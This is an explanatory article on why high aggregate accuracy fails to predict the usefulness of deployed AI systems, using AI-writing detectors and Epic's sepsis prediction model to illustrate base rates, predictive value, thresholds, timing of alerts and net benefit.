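# Why high aggregate accuracy fails to predict the usefulness of deployed AI systems

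## What does an accuracy figure measure, and what does it leave out?

Aggregate accuracy is the share of an AI system's outputs that are correct across a whole test set. Developers publish it, buyers compare products by it, and researchers have long used it to decide which of two methods is better. Usefulness is the improvement in outcomes people care about, compared with not using the system, after subtracting everything spent or lost by using it. A highly accurate system can have zero or negative usefulness. In *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) objected to using accuracy even to rank learning algorithms against each other.

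Software that detects AI-written student work is a recent example of the gap between accuracy and usefulness. Turnitin (2023), whose plagiarism checker many universities use, announced a detector that in its own lab caught 97% of text written by ChatGPT and GPT-3 and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 100 human texts. Vanderbilt University disabled it within months. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), its staff calculated that a 1% error rate would mean about 750 wrong labels among the 75,000 papers the university had submitted the year before. The University of Waterloo, in Canada, also dropped the detector after staff tested it, found its advantages inconclusive and judged that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, according to *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025). Washington State University cancelled its contract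 in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) counted 148,547 assessments run through the detector there in one term, which at a 1% error rate means about 1,485 wrong flags. The university's hearing boards had also cleared the student in a third of their AI cases from 2023 to 2025 because the accuser's only evidence was a detector result.

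Critics dispute the company's 1% figure, but these universities could accept it and still decide against the product because of what an accuracy figure leaves out.

### The table of errors

Suppose a system checks for a condition and either raises an alarm or stays silent. An alarm is a true positive if the condition is present and a false positive if it is absent. Silence is a false negative if the condition is present and a true negative if it is absent. The table below shows the number of each outcome for an invented system that screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition.

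| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 true positives | 495 false positives | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 false negatives | 9,405 true negatives | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, b, is the share of cases in which the condition is present, here 1%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged: 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Aggregate accuracy adds the two correct cells and divides by everyone, and it comes to 9,495 of 10,000, about 95%. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, write it as a weighted average of the other two:

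accuracy = b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × specificity

When the people a system is meant to find make up 1% of those it assesses (b = 1%), specificity has 99% of the weight in its accuracy score. Sensitivity, the share of the target group that the system finds, therefore has almost no effect on the score.

The person who receives an alarm wants to know something that none of these figures answers directly, namely how likely the alarm is to be right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true cases. By Bayes' theorem,

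PPV = b × sensitivity / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

In the example, the PPV is 90 of 585, or about 15%, so more than five in six alarms are false even though the system is 95% accurate. Sensitivity is easy to mistake for PPV because both count the flagged people who have the condition, but sensitivity divides that count by everyone who has the condition, and PPV divides it by everyone flagged. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe the difference in terms of time. Sensitivity and specificity start from the true outcome, which nobody knows when the system makes its prediction, while PPV starts from the prediction, which is all the clinician has at that point.

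A system that never raises an alarm would miss all 100 true cases but be right about the other 9,900 people. Its accuracy would be 99%, four percentage points higher than that of the system that found 90 of the cases. Van Calster and colleagues state the general rule that the further the base rate is from one half, the easier it is to beat a real model on accuracy by giving everyone the more common label.

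### Thresholds and ranking

Most such systems produce a score, often an estimated probability, and somebody picks a threshold above which the system raises an alert or a person acts. The counts in the table depend on that threshold. Suppose the hospital in the example moves to a stricter one, at which sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 99%. There are now 60 true alarms and 99 false ones. PPV rises to 38% and accuracy to 98.6%, but 30 more people with the condition get no warning. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the condition is and how much harm the false alarms do. Accuracy rises in either case, and would keep rising toward the silent system's 99% if the threshold were made stricter still.

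One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to score only how well the system ranks cases. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. The silent system in effect gives everyone the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 even though its accuracy can be high. AUC also doesn't change just because the condition becomes rarer.

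A model can rank patients well and still lead to poor decisions, so Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC is high enough to establish that a model is useful. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant and reached an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the order of the patients would stay the same. But no woman's estimated risk could then exceed 1%, so none would reach the commonly recommended 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

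### Usefulness is a comparison

Everything so far describes a system's outputs, but usefulness is the difference between what happens with the system and what happens without it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the utility of generative AI as what a person can achieve toward a goal after using the system minus what they could achieve before, for a given setting and time span. The right "before" depends on the question. Testing whether a tool helps during a task requires a comparison with the same person working unaided, while testing whether it leaves people more skilled requires a comparison with their own ability before they ever used it. A tool might help people during a task without leaving them more skilled, or the reverse.

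The baseline matters in practice because people are usually already doing the job without the system, so even perfectly correct alerts can add nothing. A hospital at the University of California, Davis, tried a chest-worn sensor that tracked patients' vital signs and sent alerts. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that the hospital ran the sensor alongside its existing monitors and declined to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over them. One nurse there said that staff were catching the sickest patients faster than the device did.

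A system can also be accurate and do harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical medical center that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and gives the treatment only to patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center has withdrawn treatment from the patients who would have benefited from it. These patients now die sooner, which fits the model's predictions and widens the difference in survival between the two groups. If the center checks the AUC after deployment, it finds the AUC as high as before or higher.

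The case is invented, but the paper also proves that such models exist under fairly mild conditions and finds them in simulations with ordinary treatment effects. A related result concerns calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, 20% have the event, and likewise for every other risk. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze, if a model is well calibrated on the old records and stays so after doctors begin to act on it, it has changed nobody's outcome. If a model does help patients, its old predictions should stop matching outcomes, because some of the bad events no longer happen.

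### What an average takes for granted

Anyone who reads an accuracy figure as a forecast of usefulness relies on four assumptions, usually without stating them.

**Accuracy counts all errors equally.** A missed cancer and a needless referral lower accuracy by the same amount, though they are almost never equally serious. Andrew Ng's letter *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* gives a similar example from web search. Users forgive a mediocre result for an apple pie recipe, but someone who types "youtube" has one site in mind and will lose trust in a search engine that misses it.

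The plagiarism case depends more on the assumption that both kinds of error are equally harmful than on rarity. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* reports that a tenth of the submissions a detection company analyzed between October 2025 and April 2026 contained more than 80% AI-written text. With a base rate of 10% and Turnitin's own lab figures, the formula gives a PPV of about 92%. That would be excellent for a spam filter, but in misconduct cases it means that about one flagged student in twelve is innocent, and the detector gives the instructor no way to tell which one. In *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, Turnitin's product chief, Chechitelli, told instructors that the error rate was not zero and that they would have to apply their own judgment. That advice is sound, but it leaves instructors with much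 of the work the detector might have saved. Net benefit avoids the assumption of equal harm by weighting false positives against true positives at a stated ratio.

**Accuracy depends on the mix of test cases, which may differ from the mix in use.** Researchers who validate a medical test often recruit patients whose diagnosis they already know, so the proportion of sick people in the study depends on budget and convenience. Grunau and Linn discuss a study of 350 patients in which doctors compared an exercise electrocardiogram with an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. Coronary disease was present in 65% of the patients, and the electrocardiogram's accuracy was 71%. With the same sensitivity (60%) and specificity (91%), accuracy would be 89% in a population where 5% have the disease and 63% where 90% have it. The PPV (the share of positive results that are correct), calculated from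 their counts, would be about 26% in the first population and 98% in the second. A positive result is therefore much less reliable in the population where accuracy is higher. Other differences in the mix matter too. Ng's letter mentions a speech recognizer with a high average score but poor results for British accents, which would barely affect the average if the test set had few British speakers.

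An accuracy figure leaves out how people respond to a system's outputs. A correct alarm that nobody follows has no effect on the patient. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a survey about one sepsis warning system in which 30% of nurses and 9% of providers reported that an alert had changed how they managed the patient. People can also follow outputs too readily. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* summarizes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used AI predictions to judge which remotely monitored patients needed urgent care. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while inaccurate ones sharply reduced it. The accuracy of nurse and algorithm together therefore has to be measured directly, because it can't be worked out from the accuracy of each alone.

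**The test's notion of a correct answer matches the user's.** *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that a metric can be consistent and honestly reported yet fail to capture the capability the evaluator wants to compare. Mondal and Bhardwaj's cases include a health care algorithm whose designers had it predict costs to the insurer, though its purpose was to find patients who needed care. Such a model could predict every bill correctly and still send help to the wrong people. Similarly, the detectors estimate how likely it is that a text contains AI writing, but the dean wants to know whether the student broke a rule. A correct flag does not settle that on a course that permits AI help.

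### Benchmark scores for language models

A language model such as ChatGPT answers in free text, so there is often no alarm and no table of four cells, but its headline score is still an average of the same kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and evaluators usually report the proportion of outputs that are correct. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards institute in February 2026, points out that this proportion can stand for two things. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions that the set in effect samples. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions that resemble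 the benchmark's, and these may not resemble what users ask.

The four assumptions carry over with little change. Each question normally counts equally, whatever a wrong answer would cost. The benchmark's designers choose the mix of questions. Nobody acts on the answers, and the marking rule decides what is correct. A language model may also answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, which adds another layer of averaging. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, asking each question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, those five models averaged 85.8%.

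## Why can an accurate alarm be wrong most of the time?

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. The early signs are vague, so hospitals use software that monitors medical records and warns staff. The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic Systems' medical records software, is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care. It gives every adult patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it several times an hour, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital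 has chosen.

Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. Outside researchers have tested both versions on hundreds of thousands of hospital visits.

### Version 1

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. A University of Michigan team tested it on close to 40,000 stays at their own hospital and got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts on 18% of all patients, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A clinician who checked each flagged patient once, at the first alert, would have needed to check eight to find one case.

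Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from the outcome label, the rule for deciding which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, pointed out that a model trained this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. Clinicians also miss some cases, and a warning would be most useful in those.

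Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score, and the hospital later records a diagnosis of sepsis. Anyone who then compares scores with diagnoses counts the high score as a success, although the doctor's suspicion produced it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage. Singh thought the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, and he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

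Epic objected that the Michigan team had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It also said the model would likely have identified 183 patients in the study whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would have missed more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on it. The 183 patients are a better argument, because they had sepsis, the model flagged them, and they had not received antibiotics in time. But they were 7% of the sepsis cases, and the model flagged about 7,000 stays, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients for each one they might have helped. According to STAT, the software sent so many alerts in practice that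 doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

### Version 2 and the base rate

For version 2, Epic adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review) and moved to a more flexible kind of model that each hospital can retrain on its own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still ran version 1, according to Epic figures cited in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). In that study, Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, with version 1 running silently in the background for comparison. At each site they set the threshold so that version 2 caught 60% of the sepsis cases. The table gives their results, with accuracy calculated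 from the base rate, sensitivity and specificity.

| Health system | Base rate | AUC | Specificity | Accuracy | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 82% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 86% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 93% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 95% | 20% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and PPVs between 7% and 14%. Even with version 2, at least 74% of the flagged patients at every site did not have sepsis.

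The results from MetroHealth show why. It had the highest AUC and an accuracy of 95%, and four out of five alerts were false. The PPV formula is easier to follow here if it is written in odds:

odds of sepsis after an alert = odds before the alert × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which is 0.60 / 0.04, or 15. Before any alert, a patient's probability of developing sepsis was 1.8%, or odds of about 1 to 55. An alert raises the odds to 15 to 55, a probability of about 21%, which matches the measured 20% apart from rounding. The alert is quite informative because it makes sepsis more than ten times as likely, but it is still usually wrong because sepsis was so unlikely beforehand. For half of the alerts to be right, an alert would have to multiply the odds by 55, which would require cutting false alarms among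 patients without sepsis from 4% to about 1.1% while still catching as many cases.

The Oregon hospital had a lower AUC than MetroHealth and three times its false positive rate, but a larger share of its alerts were correct (a higher PPV) because sepsis was more than three times as common there. A hospital comparing only the two AUCs would wrongly expect MetroHealth's alerts to be correct more often.

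Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within a single hospital group. They ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham and scored it against three official definitions of sepsis. The definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting gave the highest AUC, 0.94, but only 1.2% of visits met it, and the PPV was 6.8%. Under the consensus definition they had trained the model on, the AUC was lower (0.89), but 2.9% of visits counted as sepsis and the PPV was 11.4%. Increasing the threshold raised the PPV, but never above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

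The 60% sensitivity in the study of four health systems doesn't cover all sepsis cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining cases there means catching about 42% of the total.

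### Counting stays or counting alerts

The figures so far treat a whole hospital visit as one case, which counts as flagged if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold. Nurses, however, see an alert at a particular moment and have to decide what to do about it.

When Wong and colleagues judged each prediction separately by whether sepsis began within the next four hours, the PPV was between 2% and 4%. Staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts, depending on the site, to find one such case. The base rate explains most of this too. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who develops sepsis has at most 16 scores in the four hours before onset. That patient's earlier scores all count as negatives, as do all the scores of patients who never develop sepsis. At MetroHealth, the reported sensitivity, specificity and PPV imply that only about 0.25% of the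 predictions were followed by sepsis within four hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of counting in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, and 3.3% of those stays involved sepsis. They first did the usual analysis per stay, taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the entire stay for patients without it. The AUC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 there were about six false alerts for each true one.

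They then went through the same stays hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They averaged the hourly AUCs, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The AUC was now 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

The per-stay analysis overstates the model's performance because it uses the time of onset, which nobody on the ward knows in advance, to choose which scores to count. If a patient sets off two false alerts on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the analysis ignores Monday's alerts because it counts only scores from the last eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had much less time to trigger a false alert, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

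The whole-stay analysis probably also scores higher because it includes many easy comparisons, such as a gravely ill patient against someone who left the emergency department within an hour or two after a minor complaint. The hourly analysis compares only patients who are still in the hospital at the same point in their stay, who tend to be more alike. The Massachusetts data support this explanation. More than two-thirds of the visits there were emergency visits that ended without admission. For the consensus definition, the AUC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart.

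Hospitals with too many alerts often mute them for some hours after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell further, to 0.53, which is close to chance. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early for it to count as correct, and the mute then silences the later alert that would have come at the right time. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it reduces interruptions, but they note that it can't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

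The drop to 0.62 is probably larger than most hospitals would see, because Tufts tested the general version of the model without retraining it on local patients. Wong and colleagues tested locally trained versions and measured AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for single predictions over four hours, and Dutta and colleagues, also using a locally trained version, got 0.84 over eight hours. The share of alerts that were false varied much less between studies. At Tufts and at all four systems in the larger study, a single prediction above the threshold was right no more than about one time in 20.

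The better way of counting depends on how the hospital uses the scores. If a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, counting per stay is closer to what staff experience, and Wong and colleagues estimate that such a list would hold four to eight patients for each true case. If a high score interrupts a nurse with a message to act now, the hospital needs the figures per prediction. Those figures depend on how many hours ahead the analyst looks, and no number is obviously correct.

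### Alerts that arrive after the doctor has acted

A correct alert adds nothing if the doctor has already ordered the antibiotics. To find out how often version 1 flagged patients before doctors acted, Kamran and colleagues evaluated it three times on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, each time excluding more of its later scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
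| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

A sign of suspicion here means an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient formally met the criteria. The last row is therefore the relevant one for a clinician who wants an early warning, and its AUC is no better than chance.

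Leakage from the doctors' decisions seems to account for only some of the fall. A good part of the rest seems to come from the record holding less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a basic model of their own that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Between the last two rows, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

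The timing problem appeared in Texas too. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, studied about 146,000 visits. Nearly a third of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. When only alerts within a six-hour window for sepsis counted, the PPV dropped to 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes.

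Version 2 does much better on timing. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model detected, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues tested the model at Mass General Brigham using the consensus definition. The AUC hardly changed when they dropped scores that followed orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order.

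The label still misses sepsis that nobody suspected, because under the consensus definition as researchers apply it to medical records, a patient counts as having sepsis only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the model flags a patient with unsuspected sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. These validations therefore can't measure how many patients version 2 would find whom doctors would have missed altogether. The alerts were also live at the four health systems, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 replaced version 1.

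### When a mostly wrong alert still helps

An alert with a low PPV can still be useful. Suppose a nurse takes five minutes to check a patient. Finding one true case takes 25 minutes of work with a PPV of 20%, and about two hours with a PPV of 4%. Either might be worthwhile for a condition as deadly as sepsis. False alerts do more harm if staff give antibiotics to flagged patients without checking them first, or if there are so many that staff ignore the true ones. Dutta and colleagues calculated that version 2 had a positive net benefit only where false alerts did little harm.

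It takes a trial to show whether patients benefit, and one of the more encouraging trials used version 1, the weaker model. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to a system that sent the model's flags to the treating staff and a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a review, reports that among the 598 patients with sepsis, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flags and 3.0 hours with standard care. The median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 was 24.1 with the flags and 22.5 with standard care. In an interview with Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, the director credited people, process and technology working together, and said the results were good enough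 for the hospital to end the trial early.

Trials that stop early because of good results tend to overstate the effect, and this one took place at a single hospital. It also can't separate the model's effect from the pharmacists', because the control group had neither. Some evidence suggests that much of the benefit came from the response to the alert. Kamran and colleagues cite a study of the same model in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner.

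A trial in Thailand used a model with an AUC of 0.93, far above anything measured for version 1. The alerts raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, according to the same review. The hospital was already treating patients quickly, so even an excellent model could not speed up treatment much.

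In SCREEN, the largest randomized trial, Arabi and colleagues tested a sepsis alert that used no machine learning. It went off when a patient showed at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The alert went to the nurses and the medical team, and the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required the bedside nurse and a physician to acknowledge it. The trial covered 60,055 patients on wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert first ran silently on every ward, and then groups of wards switched to the visible alert in random order until all of them had it.

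The results are hard to interpret. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients with the alert died in the hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% without it. After adjustment for the calendar period and for differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval, 7% to 23% lower). Some adjustment of this kind is necessary because, in this design, patients in the alert group were admitted later on average. More of them were therefore admitted during the pandemic, and 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the whole benefit then depends on the statistical model having captured those changes correctly. Patients in the alert group were also more likely to start dialysis or similar kidney treatment and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis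 screening decreases mortality* criticized the published article for concluding that the alert reduced deaths without discussing how small the absolute difference was.

Studies without randomization report larger benefits. TREWS, a machine learning system from Johns Hopkins, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they had received antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician promptly confirmed died less often than the others. This fits the idea that an alert helps when someone acts on it, but clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and the patients or wards may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

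Comparing sepsis deaths before and after a hospital introduces an alert can also mislead, because the alert may change which patients are diagnosed. Dutta and colleagues discuss one such study of Epic's model, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis once the alert was in use. The study identified patients by billing codes. If the alert leads staff to look for sepsis more carefully, they will diagnose more mild cases, and the death rate among diagnosed patients will fall even if the alert saves no lives. The same doubt applies to the 20.6% reduction in sepsis mortality that Epic's director of nursing said customers had reported.

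Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled the seven randomized trials of sepsis alerts published up to June 2024, before SCREEN's results came out. The trials included 3,409 patients with sepsis. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients received antibiotics about five minutes sooner on average, a difference that could also be due to chance. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend sepsis screening, which international guidelines strongly recommend. The interval also includes a worthwhile reduction in deaths, so the pooled trials do not show that alerts fail.

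When another meta-analysis gave the Epic Sepsis Model a pooled AUC of 0.65, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies in it had tested first-generation models, and pointed to the 2026 validation at four health systems, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is a good answer to criticism of the model's predictions, because version 2 plainly predicts better. But the validation did not measure whether patients did better, and Wong and colleagues say that the effect of version 2 on deaths still needs study.

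## How should errors be scored when some cost more than others?

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, when set to catch 60% of cases, gives staff at the University of Michigan six or seven false alerts for every true one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much good a true alert does and how much harm a false one does. Accuracy doesn't measure either, but decision theory has a simple rule for combining them, which leads to a better score.

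### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that acting on a true case gains B, compared with leaving it alone, and that acting on a non-case costs C. Acting might mean giving antibiotics, refusing a card payment or buying a house. If p is the probability that the case is a true one, acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It pays on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

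p > t, where t = C / (B + C)

The treatment threshold t depends only on the ratio of the gain from treating a true case to the harm of a needless treatment. If the gain is nine times the harm, t is 10%, and a doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above that. If the two are equal, t is 50%.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) sets out the rule that a machine learning system should make the decision with the lowest expected cost, given a separate cost for each of the four combinations of predicted and actual outcome. Under this rule, it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. In Elkan's example, a bank checks card payments for fraud. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses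 the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these values, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 23%, and a $2,000 payment when it is above about 3%. If the bank only wanted to maximize accuracy, it would refuse either payment only when the probability of fraud was above 50%.

Cost tables are easy to get wrong, and Elkan found a mistake in one that came with a well-known data set on German loan applicants. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. The 1 is lost profit, but the table leaves out the same profit when the bank earns it. Suppose the bank lends to one good and one bad applicant and turns away one of each. It earns 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. If it had lent to four people who all repaid, it would have gained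 4. The real difference is 8, but the table gives 6. The mistake doesn't change individual decisions, because the break-even probability of repayment is five in six either way, but it distorts any estimate of how much money the system made. Elkan advised counting every gain and loss from the same starting point, the situation before the decision.

### Net benefit

The threshold t also provides a way to score a whole set of decisions. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced net benefit for this purpose:

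net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of cases examined. The factor t/(1 − t) equals C/B, the harm of one false positive divided by the gain from one true positive. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) compares this factor to an exchange rate. Net benefit converts false positives into true positives, just as a wine merchant who buys in euros and sells in dollars converts one currency into the other to calculate profit.

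Net benefit is above zero when TP/FP, the odds that an alert is correct, is greater than t/(1 − t). This is equivalent to the PPV being greater than t, so whether a PPV of 13% is good enough depends on t.

In the Michigan validation by Wong and colleagues, the base rate was 4.1%, and the model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%. At those rates, 410 out of 10,000 patients develop sepsis. The model flags 246 of them, along with about 1,630 of the 9,590 who do not. If t is 10%, a false alert does one-ninth as much harm as a true alert does good, and the net benefit is 246 − 1,630/9, or about +65. The alerts are then as useful as a system that finds 65 patients with sepsis and raises no false alarms. If t is 20%, a false alert does a quarter as much harm as a true alert does good, and the net benefit is 246 − 1,630/4, or about −162. In that case, the hospital would do better to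 turn the alerts off than to keep them at this setting.

The model and the patients are the same in both calculations. Only the harm of responding to a false alert differs.

The same arithmetic for all four health systems gives the following results per 10,000 patients, calculated from rounded figures.

| Health system | AUC | Accuracy | Net benefit at t = 10% | Net benefit at t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
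| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 82% | +65 | −162 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 86% | +259 | +103 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 93% | +146 | +65 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 95% | +64 | +10 |

At t = 10%, the alerts have about the same net benefit at Michigan and MetroHealth, although accuracy is 13 percentage points higher at MetroHealth. MetroHealth has far fewer false alerts, but it also has fewer than half as many sepsis cases to find. MetroHealth's net benefit of +10 at t = 20% is within rounding error of zero. Because net benefit cannot exceed the base rate, it is a poor way to rank hospitals. It is meant for comparing policies for the same patients.

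For models tested on the same patients, ranking by accuracy is the same as ranking by net benefit at t = 50%. At that value, one false positive cancels one true positive, so net benefit is (TP − FP)/N. Adding the share of non-cases gives accuracy. At Michigan, −13.8% plus 95.9% is 82%. The share of non-cases is the same for every model, so adding it doesn't change the ranking. Accuracy is therefore a suitable way to choose a sepsis alert only if a needless response does as much harm as a timely one does good.

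Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that weighting all errors equally in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They used a language model to survey the evaluation measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. For yes-or-no classifiers, accuracy was the most common measure at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. AUC was the most common at CHIL, a health conference.

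### Acting on everyone or on no one

A positive net benefit means that a system beats doing nothing, but doing nothing may not be the realistic alternative. Many clinics already treat or test everybody in some group. The net benefit of acting on everyone is

b − (1 − b) × t/(1 − t)

where b is the base rate, and the net benefit of acting on no one is zero. A system has to beat both.

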